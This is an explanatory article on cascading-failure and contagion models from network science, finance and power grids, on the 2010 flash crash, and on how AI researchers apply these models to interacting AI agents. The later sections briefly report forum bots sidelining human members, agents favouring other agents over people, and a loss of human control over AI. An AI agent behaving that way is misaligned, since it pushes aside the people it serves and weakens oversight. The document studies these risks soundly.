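# Cascading failures and systemic contagion as a model for interacting AI agents

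## How does one failure spread through a connected system?

A cascading failure is a chain of failures in a connected system, in which each failure helps cause the next. Physicists, engineers and economists developed the theory of such chains for power grids, banking systems and epidemics, and people who study AI now use it to think about large numbers of interacting AI systems. The theory tries to explain why a system can absorb shocks for years before another shock, no bigger than the others, brings down a large part of it.

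An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human involvement. Today's agents usually run on large language models. Several agents that exchange messages or act in the same environment form a multi-agent system. Many agents may share a foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that developers use to build different applications and agents.

Network theory reduces a system to nodes and links. Nodes are the parts of the system, such as banks, power stations or agents. A link is anything that connects two nodes, such as a loan, a transmission line or a message channel. Linked nodes are called neighbours. Contagion occurs when a failure, loss or false belief passes along a link from one node to another, and a cascade is the chain that results when it keeps spreading.

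Many nodes can also fail together because they share a cause, with nothing passing between them. This is correlated failure. Suppose that one agent invents a sales figure and ten others copy it from that agent's report. That is contagion. Suppose instead that eleven agents on the same foundation model each misread the same table in the same way. Their failure is correlated, and it becomes more likely under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Someone who only counts wrong answers finds eleven either way. Cutting the links between the agents would have saved the ten that copied, and would have done nothing for agents that misread the table on their own. Economists speak of systemic risk, the risk that the system as a whole stops working, whichever way the failures come about. (The EU's AI Act contains a legal term with the same name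 and a different definition.)

### Thresholds

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) uses a contagion rule from sociology. The rule describes people who choose between two options by looking at what others have chosen, and Watts noted that the same mathematics covers parts that either work or fail. Each node has a threshold, φ, between 0 and 1. It fails once the failed share of its neighbours reaches φ, and it stays failed. Watts made a single node fail in a large random network and tracked the failures that followed.

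Take a threshold of 0.18. A node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours survives, because one in six is about 17%. Watts called a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to topple it, which means that φ is no greater than 1/k, where k is its number of neighbours. In a large and sparsely connected random network, hardly any node has two failed neighbours at the start, so a young cascade can travel only through vulnerable nodes. It can grow large only if those nodes form a connected cluster that takes up a sizeable part of the network. Watts derived the condition for this:

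Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. The condition holds when following a random link leads, on average, to more than one onward link through a vulnerable node.

Extra links have opposing effects on this sum. They add routes, which raises k(k − 1), but they also make each node less likely to fail when one neighbour does, which lowers ρₖ. Large cascades are therefore possible only within a limited range of connectivity. With a threshold of 0.18, that range is from about one to about six neighbours per node on average. Below it, the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread far, and above it, too many nodes can withstand the loss of one neighbour.

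In 1,000 trials near the upper edge of the window, Watts saw exactly one large cascade, and it took over the entire network. An observer who had seen only the other 999 trials would have had no reason to expect it. Watts described such systems as robust yet fragile. Most shocks near the edge hit stable nodes and die out, but when one reaches the vulnerable cluster, the whole cluster fails. Stable nodes then have several failed neighbours at once, and they fail too.

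Differences among nodes can make a network more or less vulnerable to cascades. Watts found that cascades occur over a wider range of conditions when thresholds vary from node to node, because some well-connected nodes then have low thresholds. Large differences in the number of links per node make a network less vulnerable to random shocks but more vulnerable to a failure that starts at a hub, one of the nodes with the most links.

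### Overload

A node in Watts's model reacts only to its neighbours. In a power grid or a data network, a failure can also spread because other nodes have to take over the failed node's work. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled this by having every pair of nodes exchange one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load. If α is 0.2, a node that normally carries 100 paths can carry 120.

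The cascade then runs in rounds. When a node fails, the paths that ran through it shift to other nodes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the paths shift again. The process stops when no node is over capacity.

The damage depends heavily on which node fails first. Motter and Lai built networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Failures at random nodes did little damage, because a random node usually carries a small load. Removing the single most loaded node, with α at 0.2, disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with α at 1, which gives each node twice the capacity it needs in normal operation, the largest connected part shrank by more than 20%. A network in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascade with α as low as 0.05, whether the first node to fail was random or the most loaded. Spare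 capacity therefore gives limited protection when traffic concentrates on a few nodes.

An overload can also appear far from the failure that caused it, instead of spreading outwards step by step. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) shows this by applying the same capacity rule to lines instead of nodes. Inspecting the neighbourhood of a failure is therefore a poor way to judge its consequences.

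### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) describes two networks in which each node relies on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected part of its own network.

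Suppose each node in network A and its partner in network B need each other to work. If an accident removes some of A's nodes, their partners in B stop. The loss also breaks A into pieces, and the nodes outside its largest piece stop too, along with their partners in B. B then breaks up along different lines, because its nodes are linked differently, and its losses stop more nodes in A. The failures go back and forth until no more nodes split off or none are left.

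A single random network keeps a large connected part as long as its surviving nodes have more than one link each on average. If it starts with an average of four links per node, that part shrinks gradually as nodes fail and disappears when only about 25% of them remain. For two such networks that depend on each other, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated a critical share of remaining nodes equal to 2.4554 divided by the average number of links, or about 61% for four links. The share of all nodes still working together drops from about 31% just above that point to zero just below it. By the same mathematics, a single network with 61% of its nodes left would still connect about 54% of the original nodes.

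Their equations also show how a collapse unfolds stage by stage. If 60% of the nodes survive the initial accident, slightly too few to prevent collapse, the share still working falls to 53%, then to 43%, 39% and 36%. The decline almost stops near 30%, and then the remaining nodes fail. An observer could easily mistake the slow phase for stability. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, notes that isolated networks break up gradually while interdependent ones collapse abruptly, and treats this contrast as a sign that interdependent networks are vulnerable.

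Hubs make a single network more robust to random failures, because those failures are unlikely to hit a hub. But in a pair of networks that depend on each other, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the more unevenly the links are distributed, the more vulnerable the pair becomes.

### Lending and fire sales

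Banks lend to each other, and a loan is a link along which a loss can travel. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, gave each bank a simple balance sheet. It owns loans to other banks, worth A, and assets such as mortgages that are hard to sell quickly, worth M. It owes money to depositors and to other banks. What it owns minus what it owes is its capital, K. The bank stays solvent as long as

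φ < (K − (1 − q)M) / A

where φ is the share of its borrowers that have defaulted and q is the price at which the hard-to-sell assets change hands, equal to 1 in normal times. Gai and Kapadia assumed that a bank spreads its loans evenly and recovers nothing from a borrower in default. The right-hand side is a threshold of Watts's kind, worked out from the accounts. As *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) shows, the two models share one structure, except that a loan has a direction and Watts's links do not.

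Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks, and capital of 5. Its threshold for failure is a loss of 25% of those loans (5/20). If it lends equally to three banks, each owes it 6.67, so a single default exceeds its capital and it fails. If it lends equally to ten, each owes it 2. It can survive two defaults, but a third brings its loss to 6 and it fails.

Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 banks of this type, with capital of 4 instead of 5. The chance that one random failure would set off a widespread crisis peaked at about 80%, when banks had three to four borrowers on average. When they averaged more than eight, at most five runs in 1,000 led to a crisis, but all 1,000 banks failed in each of those. In the version of the paper that the Bank of England issued, *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), Gai and Kapadia added that nobody should have taken the financial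 system's resilience before 2007 as a guide to its future. Their earlier paper, *A Network Model of Super-Systemic Crises* (2009), applied the argument to credit derivatives, contracts that pass the risk of a default to another party. These contracts may have made contagion rarer but more widespread.

Whether more links contain a failure or spread it can depend on the size of the first shock. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi compared a ring, where each bank owes everything to one other bank, with a complete network, where each bank owes a little to all the others. For small shocks, the complete network is the safest and the ring the most fragile, because many lenders each absorb part of the loss. Past a certain size of shock, the healthy banks together don't have enough spare money to absorb the loss, and dense links spread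 the damage to everyone. Groups of banks with few claims on one another then do better, since more of the loss falls on the failing banks' outside creditors, such as depositors.

Losses can also travel between banks that have never lent to each other, through a fire sale, which is forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell. If two banks hold the same mortgages and one sells, the price falls and the other must write down what it still holds. This differs from correlated failure because one bank's sale causes the other's loss. For the bank with capital of 5 and 80 of other assets, a 5% fall in the price of those assets costs 4. That leaves capital of 1, so a single default among its ten borrowers would make it fail. A 6.25% fall would wipe out its capital without any default. Gai and Kapadia assumed that the price drops by 10% when a tenth of the system's hard-to-sell assets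 comes onto the market. On that assumption, forced sales of about 6% of those assets would be enough to wipe out the bank's capital.

In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, fire sales made crises larger and possible under a wider range of conditions. They thought they had probably understated the effect, because the banks in their model sell only after defaulting, while real banks sell earlier. One remedy is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a set limit is crossed. In a market, it halts trading, which stops the loop in which selling lowers prices and lower prices cause more selling. Accounts of the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 also describe this loop.

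### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise spread with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. Spread can take off only when this number is above 1. In the simplest version, it equals the number of contacts times the chance of transmission at each. With five contacts and a 15% chance, it is 0.75, so a hundred cases lead to 75, those lead to about 56, and the outbreak ends after about 400 cases, including the first hundred. With five contacts and a 40% chance, it is 2, and cases can double with each round. However, the first case still has about an 8% chance of infecting nobody, and growth slows once few people remain to infect.

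The conditions derived by Watts and by Gai and Kapadia are counts of the same sort. In the banking model, a widespread crisis requires each failing vulnerable bank to reach more than one other vulnerable bank on average. But in an epidemic each contact carries a separate risk, so additional contacts only increase the danger, whereas under a threshold rule an additional healthy neighbour offers some protection. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two for networks in which nodes have similar numbers of links. A disease spreads when its transmission rate is above one divided by the average number of links, and a threshold cascade becomes possible when the threshold is below that same figure. Doubling the links from four to eight lowers the figure from 25% to 12.5%, so weaker diseases can spread, but only nodes that fail more easily can sustain a cascade.

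So it matters a lot whether an AI agent will accept a false claim from one peer, as a person can catch a virus from one contact, or only after several peers have repeated it. Answering this requires experiments on AI agents, because the theory cannot settle it.

### Doubts from finance and power engineering

Defaults can spread through loans between banks, but Glasserman and Young found in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (2013; journal version 2015) that the losses due to these links were usually modest under a wide range of assumptions about the shocks. They compared a banking system with an otherwise identical one without those loans, exposed both to the same shocks, and calculated how much of the damage the links could account for. They also compared the chance that one bank's default brings down a given set of others with the chance that those banks all fail from direct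 shocks to their own outside assets.

One of their examples shows why. A bank in the middle of the network has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outside creditors and 10 to each of four neighbouring banks, so its capital is 10. Each neighbour has capital of 5. If the middle bank loses 80, it can pay half of what it owes. Its owners lose 10, its outside creditors lose 50 and the four neighbours lose 5 each, which uses up their capital exactly. No neighbour fails unless the middle bank loses more than half of its outside assets. Failures spread much more easily if lenders are assumed to recover nothing, although Gai and Kapadia found that their broad results held when they relaxed that assumption.

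Simulations using data on real interbank loans give similar but not identical results. Gai and Kapadia summarize them as showing limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. The data are poor because banks generally report these exposures for only one day each quarter, and the reports omit a range of items.

Glasserman and Young argued that contagion can still cause substantial losses, but only through other channels, such as fire sales, a shortage of credit, or a loss of confidence that lowers the value of a bank's debts before it has missed a payment. They cite an estimate by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank regulators, that about two thirds of the losses from borrowers' credit problems in the crisis of 2007–2009 came from such write-downs and one third from actual defaults. Acemoglu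 and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model implicitly caps the size of shocks, which limits how far contagion can go. The objection is strong for extreme events, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a crisis that happens five times in a thousand adds little to average losses even if it destroys every bank.

Power engineers also caution that a map of links may be a poor guide to where failures go. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, point out that current divides among lines according to Kirchhoff's laws, the physical rules for flows in a circuit. Motter and Lai's model instead sends traffic along the shortest path, and some other models move a failed node's load to the nearest working node. In a small example from the paper, when node 2 fails, a nearest-neighbour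 model shifts its load to nodes 1 and 3. Under Kirchhoff's laws, the power flows through nodes 5 and 6 instead, and node 3 ends up carrying none.

Hines and colleagues then simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and in a standard test network. They compared the share of generators that nodes could no longer reach, a measure based on the grid's map, with the size of the blackout in a model that approximates the physics. The two showed similar trends on average but matched weakly for individual failures, with a correlation of 0.477 over all the simulations of the 40 areas and 0.210 when the failed nodes were random. Many failures that scored below 10% on the map-based measure led to very large blackouts. In the physical model, removing the ten nodes with the least traffic blacked out 5% of the load on average, and removing the ten with the most blacked out 72%. An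 earlier study had instead used a map-based model to argue that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage.

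## What happened in the flash crash of 2010, and did interacting algorithms cause it?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down that day, fell by about another 5% in a few minutes, then recovered most of that within half an hour. No economic news explained either move. The evidence indicates that one very large automated sale took place when the market was short of buyers, and that fast trading firms probably made the fall steeper. Because algorithms did much of the trading that day, writers on AI often cite the crash as a case of algorithms triggering one another's trades, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

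The standard chronology comes from a September 2010 report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The staffs relied in part on an early version of *The Flash Crash* (2010), a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, some of whom worked for the CFTC. The two accounts therefore don't independently confirm each other.

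### Thirty-six minutes

Investors had been nervous all day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart* by the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall in the market. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Waddell & Reed used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

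The first buyers included high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades moved the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

The high-frequency firms soon began to sell what they had bought, and they traded heavily with one another. According to the regulators' staffs, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, automatically paused trading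 for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange carried none out. The price had fallen 5.1% since 2:32. After the exchange reopened with an auction, the price steadied and then rose 6.4% by 3:08.

Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45. Trading systems at many firms had paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Each pause protected one firm, but together they removed a large share of the buyers. Some sell orders then matched with stub quotes, which are placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms post when they don't want to trade. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities that had taken place between 2:40 and 3:00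 at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level.

The crash therefore combined contagion with correlated failure. Arbitrageurs spread the selling from one market to another, while the firms that stopped trading reacted separately to the same fall in prices.

### The loop between volume and selling

An algorithm that sells in proportion to volume relies on volume as an indicator that buyers are available. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, its target for the next is 1,800. Suppose high-frequency firms then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000 a minute. The target rises to 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived. The algorithm's sales push the price down, the high-frequency firms trade more, and volume rises again. Falling prices lead to more selling in any fire sale, but in this loop rising volume does too. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight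 times what it had been earlier in the day.

The brokerage Themis Trading concluded that the real problem was the circular trading, not the order. But judging by the regulators' figures it quotes, the loop seems to have been weaker than the 9% rule implies. High-frequency firms traded about 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, a third of the total, so about 424,000 changed hands. Nine percent of that is roughly 38,000, yet the algorithm sold only about 35,000 in the whole 13 minutes before the pause. It must have fallen behind its target just as volume surged. One possible reason is that about half of its orders were limit orders, which wait for someone to accept a stated price.

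The order alone can't explain the crash either. About 40,000 contracts were still unsold when trading stopped at 2:45. The algorithm sold most of them within minutes, but prices rose because buyers had come back.

### What the trading records show

In the published 2017 version of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small. They classified the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They based this classification only on behaviour from 3 to 5 May, so what an account did during the crash on 6 May could not affect its label.

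The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings with price changes, second by second. While prices fell, the pattern changed significantly for market makers but not for high-frequency traders. High-frequency traders accounted for 29% of volume that day, down from their usual 34%. Neither group was willing to hold enough contracts to absorb the sale. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and market makers no more than 1,500, while long-term sellers were trying to sell about 30,000 more than long-term buyers wanted.

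High-frequency traders could have contributed to the crash even though their trading pattern did not change, because the same behaviour can do little harm in a calm market and much more in a thin one. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of all purchases that took up a standing offer, but 58% of those made just before the price rose. They were buying the last contracts at the old price, ahead of slower traders, and they sold in much the same way before price falls. In the 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that this kind of trading speeds up a price move that has already begun, and wrote that these firms "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published article does not contain that statement, and in it they decline to draw causal conclusions from their comparison because prices and holdings influence each other.

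### Fragmented markets and the case against Sarao

The same US shares trade on about a dozen exchanges. Arbitrageurs normally connect these exchanges by buying where a large seller has pushed the price down and reselling where there are more buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The Flash Crash* that these connections weakened just before the crash and left the large seller with only the buyers in its own market. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that prices for the same security began to differ unusually between exchanges seconds before the plunge. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

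At the widest gap, E-minis were on sale for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that trading under these conditions cost the large seller, Waddell & Reed, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would mean the crash hurt a firm suspected of causing it. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, also found that fragmentation helps explain the extreme price moves.

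If they are right, links between markets had opposite effects at different stages. Arbitrage first spread the selling to the stock market, which also gave the seller access to more buyers. When arbitrage broke down, the selling was concentrated in the futures market. Similarly, in the banking models, loans between banks share out small losses but pass on large ones.

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, maintained that its market had stayed orderly. It pointed out that in some minutes E-mini prices moved within a range a fifth as wide as SPY's. But those minutes were between 2:45 and 2:50, mostly after the pause, so the comparison is weak evidence about the fall.

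In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, or placing orders without intending them to be filled. The government alleged that his large sell orders had misled other traders about supply and helped cause the crash. To test this, Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the standing orders in the E-mini market millisecond by millisecond. They found a large surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the current one. On other days, such surpluses had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao and that he could not have foreseen it, but they could not rule out that some algorithm had reacted to his orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, which established his intent but not what effect his orders had. Prosecutors themselves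 said he had switched his program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall.

Aldrich and colleagues instead support the regulators' explanation. In their simulation, a large sale in an unsettled market can produce a crash without any news, and the risk depends on the ratio of fast traders to long-term investors. They were less sure that the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of SPY trades had been increasingly delayed, and the data feed began marking them as late when the delay reached 90 seconds. Prices recovered immediately after both this change and the pause, so the timing can't show which one ended the crash. No outside analyst has had access to the code of the algorithms that traded that day, and nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of them removed to see whether the crash would still happen.

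### Retellings by writers on AI

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain opened a 2024 article in *The Atlantic* about AI agents with the crash, writing that bots had briefly wiped out $1 trillion. He was more cautious later that year in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), where he called the investigations of the crash "somewhat equivocal". His concern was that people design or train each automated system for a world that does not yet contain the others.

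Zittrain's other example fits that concern better. Two Amazon sellers offered the same second-hand book. The first set its price at 99% of the second's, and the second charged about 30% more than the first. Each round multiplied the price by roughly 1.29, enough to take a $20 book past $2 million in 46 rounds. Neither rule would have raised the price this way alone, so the interaction was the whole cause, whereas the flash crash also involved a $4.1 billion sale by a real investor.

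*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, states in Case Study 10 that high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. This is closer to the evidence than Zittrain's article, although the report cites the 2017 study for a judgment that comes from the 2014 version. The report's main text describes the crash less carefully, as trading agents falling into an unexpected feedback loop.

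*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control over AI, because firms had spent years handing trading over to machines before anything went wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes it as a failure in which many agents respond to the same signal at once. That description fits the firms that stopped trading but leaves out the arbitrage that spread the selling between markets.

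The $1 trillion figure in several of these accounts is an estimate of how far the market value of US shares had dropped at the lowest point, and most of that value returned within about 20 minutes. Aldrich and colleagues put the temporary loss at hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Other precedents

The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, which people often mention alongside the flash crash, began inside one firm. In late July, the US brokerage started installing new trading software on eight servers in stages and missed one. When the software went into use on 1 August, an order marker it relied on activated an old, defective function on that server. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, because the old function no longer registered when an order was complete. Knight lost more than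 $460 million. Other firms' algorithms traded with it, but they didn't cause the error, and disconnecting that server would have stopped it.

The market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014 is a better example of interaction. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, a very large move for such a short time. Five US agencies studied the trading records and reported in 2015 that they had found no single cause. Trading was heavy, but in the preceding hour firms had sharply reduced the amounts they were offering to buy or sell at each price. No order was comparable to Waddell & Reed's. Kirilenko and colleagues thought that events of this kind might be part of a "new normal". The lack of a known trigger is only indirect evidence that interaction caused the move, because investigators may have missed one.

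The mechanism of the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 is much clearer. Amazon's account traces it to the automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services rely on. One program writes plans that list the addresses in use, and several copies of a second program apply them. While one copy was running unusually late, another applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The late copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because its check that the plan was current was out of date by then. The clean-up deleted that old plan, so DynamoDB's main address in the affected region no longer led anywhere. Engineers had to repair the fault by hand because the automation could not.

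Each program followed its own instructions, and the failure came from the order in which they acted. The failure then cascaded. Without the DynamoDB database, the system that manages Amazon's rented servers lost track of many machines. When the database came back after nearly three hours, that system had to handle so many machines at once that it stalled. New servers did not start normally until about 14 hours after the first failure. Amazon switched off the address automation worldwide while it worked on a fix.

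### Circuit breakers and their record

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but the crash on 6 May did not trigger it. Halting trading required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, or 20% after 2:30 p.m. Since 2013, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close has halted trading for 15 minutes if it comes before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

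Regulators also introduced limits for individual securities, starting with a trial version in June 2010. Under the current rule, exchanges may not carry out trades outside a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes, which prevents trades like those in Accenture at one cent. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, and wider at the start and end of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

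On 24 August 2015, these limits caused a new problem because they halted each security without regard to others whose prices depended on it. Prices fell sharply at the opening, though not far enough to halt the whole market, and the SEC's staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halted securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they could not value those holdings reliably while some of the shares were not trading. Many funds fell much further than the shares they owned, which triggered more halts.

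China had a worse experience with trading halts. From 1 January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. Prices reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said some investors had rushed to sell as prices neared the limit, fearing they would be unable to sell later, and that this had pushed prices closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The limits were also only two percentage points apart, so a small further fall after the first halt was enough to end the day's trading. Chinese shares were already dropping, so prices might have fallen that far without the rule, and two days of trading are too few to tell.

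The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices did not reach the second limit, at 13%, on any of those days, and an industry working group that reviewed the halts found no significant magnet effect. The gap between the two limits was wider than in China, which may have helped, but the two markets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that.

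## Who applies this model to AI agents, and what do they claim?

Writers on AI have borrowed both the theory of cascades and the trading halts that markets use to limit them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, gives the broadest treatment. Legal scholars, a philosopher and central bankers have drawn on the same ideas. Most argue by analogy with finance, power grids or epidemics, and they offer few experiments on AI agents.

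### Larger, faster and denser networks

The foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025, with Lewis Hammond as lead author and 43 other contributors. They expect networks to change as AI agents take over roles from people. Networks may become larger because software is easy to copy, faster because agents communicate and act more quickly than people, and denser, with more links per node, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner.

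Greater speed mainly leaves people less time to step in. The effect of denser links depends on whether failures spread among agents like a disease or by a threshold rule like Watts's, and Hammond and colleagues do not say which applies.

They ran a small experiment on how errors build up when AI systems rewrite each other's text. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite would produce a fall of that size.

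The experiment shows that small losses can add up along a chain, but it doesn't show a failure that multiplies, because each version led to only one other. The score also can't distinguish false statements from facts that a humorous version left out. Both models are several generations old, so the rate of loss is weak evidence about current agents. Instructions could suffer similar losses when one agent delegates a task to another, which delegates part of it again, but the experiment didn't test that.

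Agents may also change the network by choosing whom to deal with. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents may prefer other agents to people because other agents respond faster, cost less or are more compatible, or because of bias. They mention an online forum where bots meant to improve discussions ended up talking to one another and sidelining the human members. If many agents favour the same few partners, those partners become hubs, and in many of the network models the failure of a hub does the most damage. A developer could also accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of agents with a single update.

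Hammond and colleagues also count foundation models as hubs, since a few of them may come to power most agents. This blurs the difference between contagion and correlated failure. If a thousand agents have the same flaw because they run on the same model, none of them caught it from another, and cutting the links between them would not help. Hammond and colleagues do recommend remedies that suit correlated failure, such as using a variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike.

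### Feedback, chaos and enforced pauses

Agents that adapt to one another can become unstable even if each works well alone. For example, a single program using Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards which actions work best, is certain to find the best strategy under modest conditions. Several Q-learners with partly conflicting interests may instead keep reacting to each other's changes and never settle. Hammond and colleagues also cite research on second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders in these auctions do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but automated bidders that keep adjusting to one another may never arrive at those bids.

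Adaptation can also produce chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome. In some mathematical models of learning, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. In others, a slight change in how often agents try something new abruptly changes which outcomes are stable. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition. The sudden collapse of interdependent networks looks similar, but it happens because parts of the networks fail, whereas these agents keep working and change their strategies.

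Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that little of this evidence comes from modern AI. They knew of no case of chaos in the most advanced systems, and researchers had mostly studied these effects in "small, abstract games with simple AI systems and learning algorithms". One of the few examples with foundation models was a loop between GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, which was stable or unstable depending on the first input. Results about learning algorithms may also apply poorly to agents whose underlying model doesn't change while they work, although such agents can still adapt to what they read.

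For safety-critical areas, the report nevertheless suggests rules that resemble market circuit breakers. Regulators could require systems to stop interacting, or to return to earlier strategies, when their behaviour crosses a set limit. They could also control whether models update at the same time, restrict how much and how often agents learn, or cap the number of agents that interact, for example by charging more for access at busy times, as some cities do for roads.

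These rules address different problems. A pause can stop contagion by preventing one agent's action from triggering another's. Staggered updates reduce correlated failure because a faulty update reaches only some agents at first. Returning to an earlier strategy changes what an agent does next but does not undo trades it has already made or messages it has already sent. Hammond and colleagues present no test of these measures on AI agents. The precedent they cite is the trading pause during the flash crash, and it is uncertain whether that pause ended the fall in prices.

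### Rare disasters and early intervention

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, focuses more on how governments should prepare for disasters they can't predict than on how agents interact. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), he applies the term "black swan" to AI. Nassim Taleb popularised the term for events that are extreme, hard to foresee and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt suggests that AI might, for example, disable critical infrastructure or destabilise political institutions. He argues that companies have little reason to prevent such harm because most of it would fall on others. In his view, the laws that the United States and the European Union were then considering dealt mainly with immediate risks.

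Kolt recommends that regulators try to anticipate large-scale harm, use methods that can keep up with widespread use of AI, and keep testing new ones. He also wants them to give worst-case outcomes more weight when comparing costs and benefits, and to combine strategies that are unlikely to fail together. For instance, if every safeguard relied on companies' own safety tests, a flaw in those tests could make all the safeguards fail at once.

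Network theory offers some support for this, because in Watts's model a total collapse can come without warning. But this also makes the claim hard to test, since even a dangerous system could go a long time without a disaster. Kolt's examples of past black swans are the 2008 recession, the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and AI caused none of them. Much of the AI harm he documents is more ordinary, such as the unreliable answers that led the programming forum Stack Overflow to ban text from ChatGPT.

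Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) draw more directly on network theory in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*. They argue that AI systems and their surroundings behave like other complex systems, with feedback loops, sudden changes and cascades. Cohen, a mathematician, co-wrote a book on complex networks with Havlin, one of the researchers who developed the model of interdependent networks. The paper reuses that model's example of power and computer networks and suggests that similar cascades "could—and perhaps already do—arise in AI".

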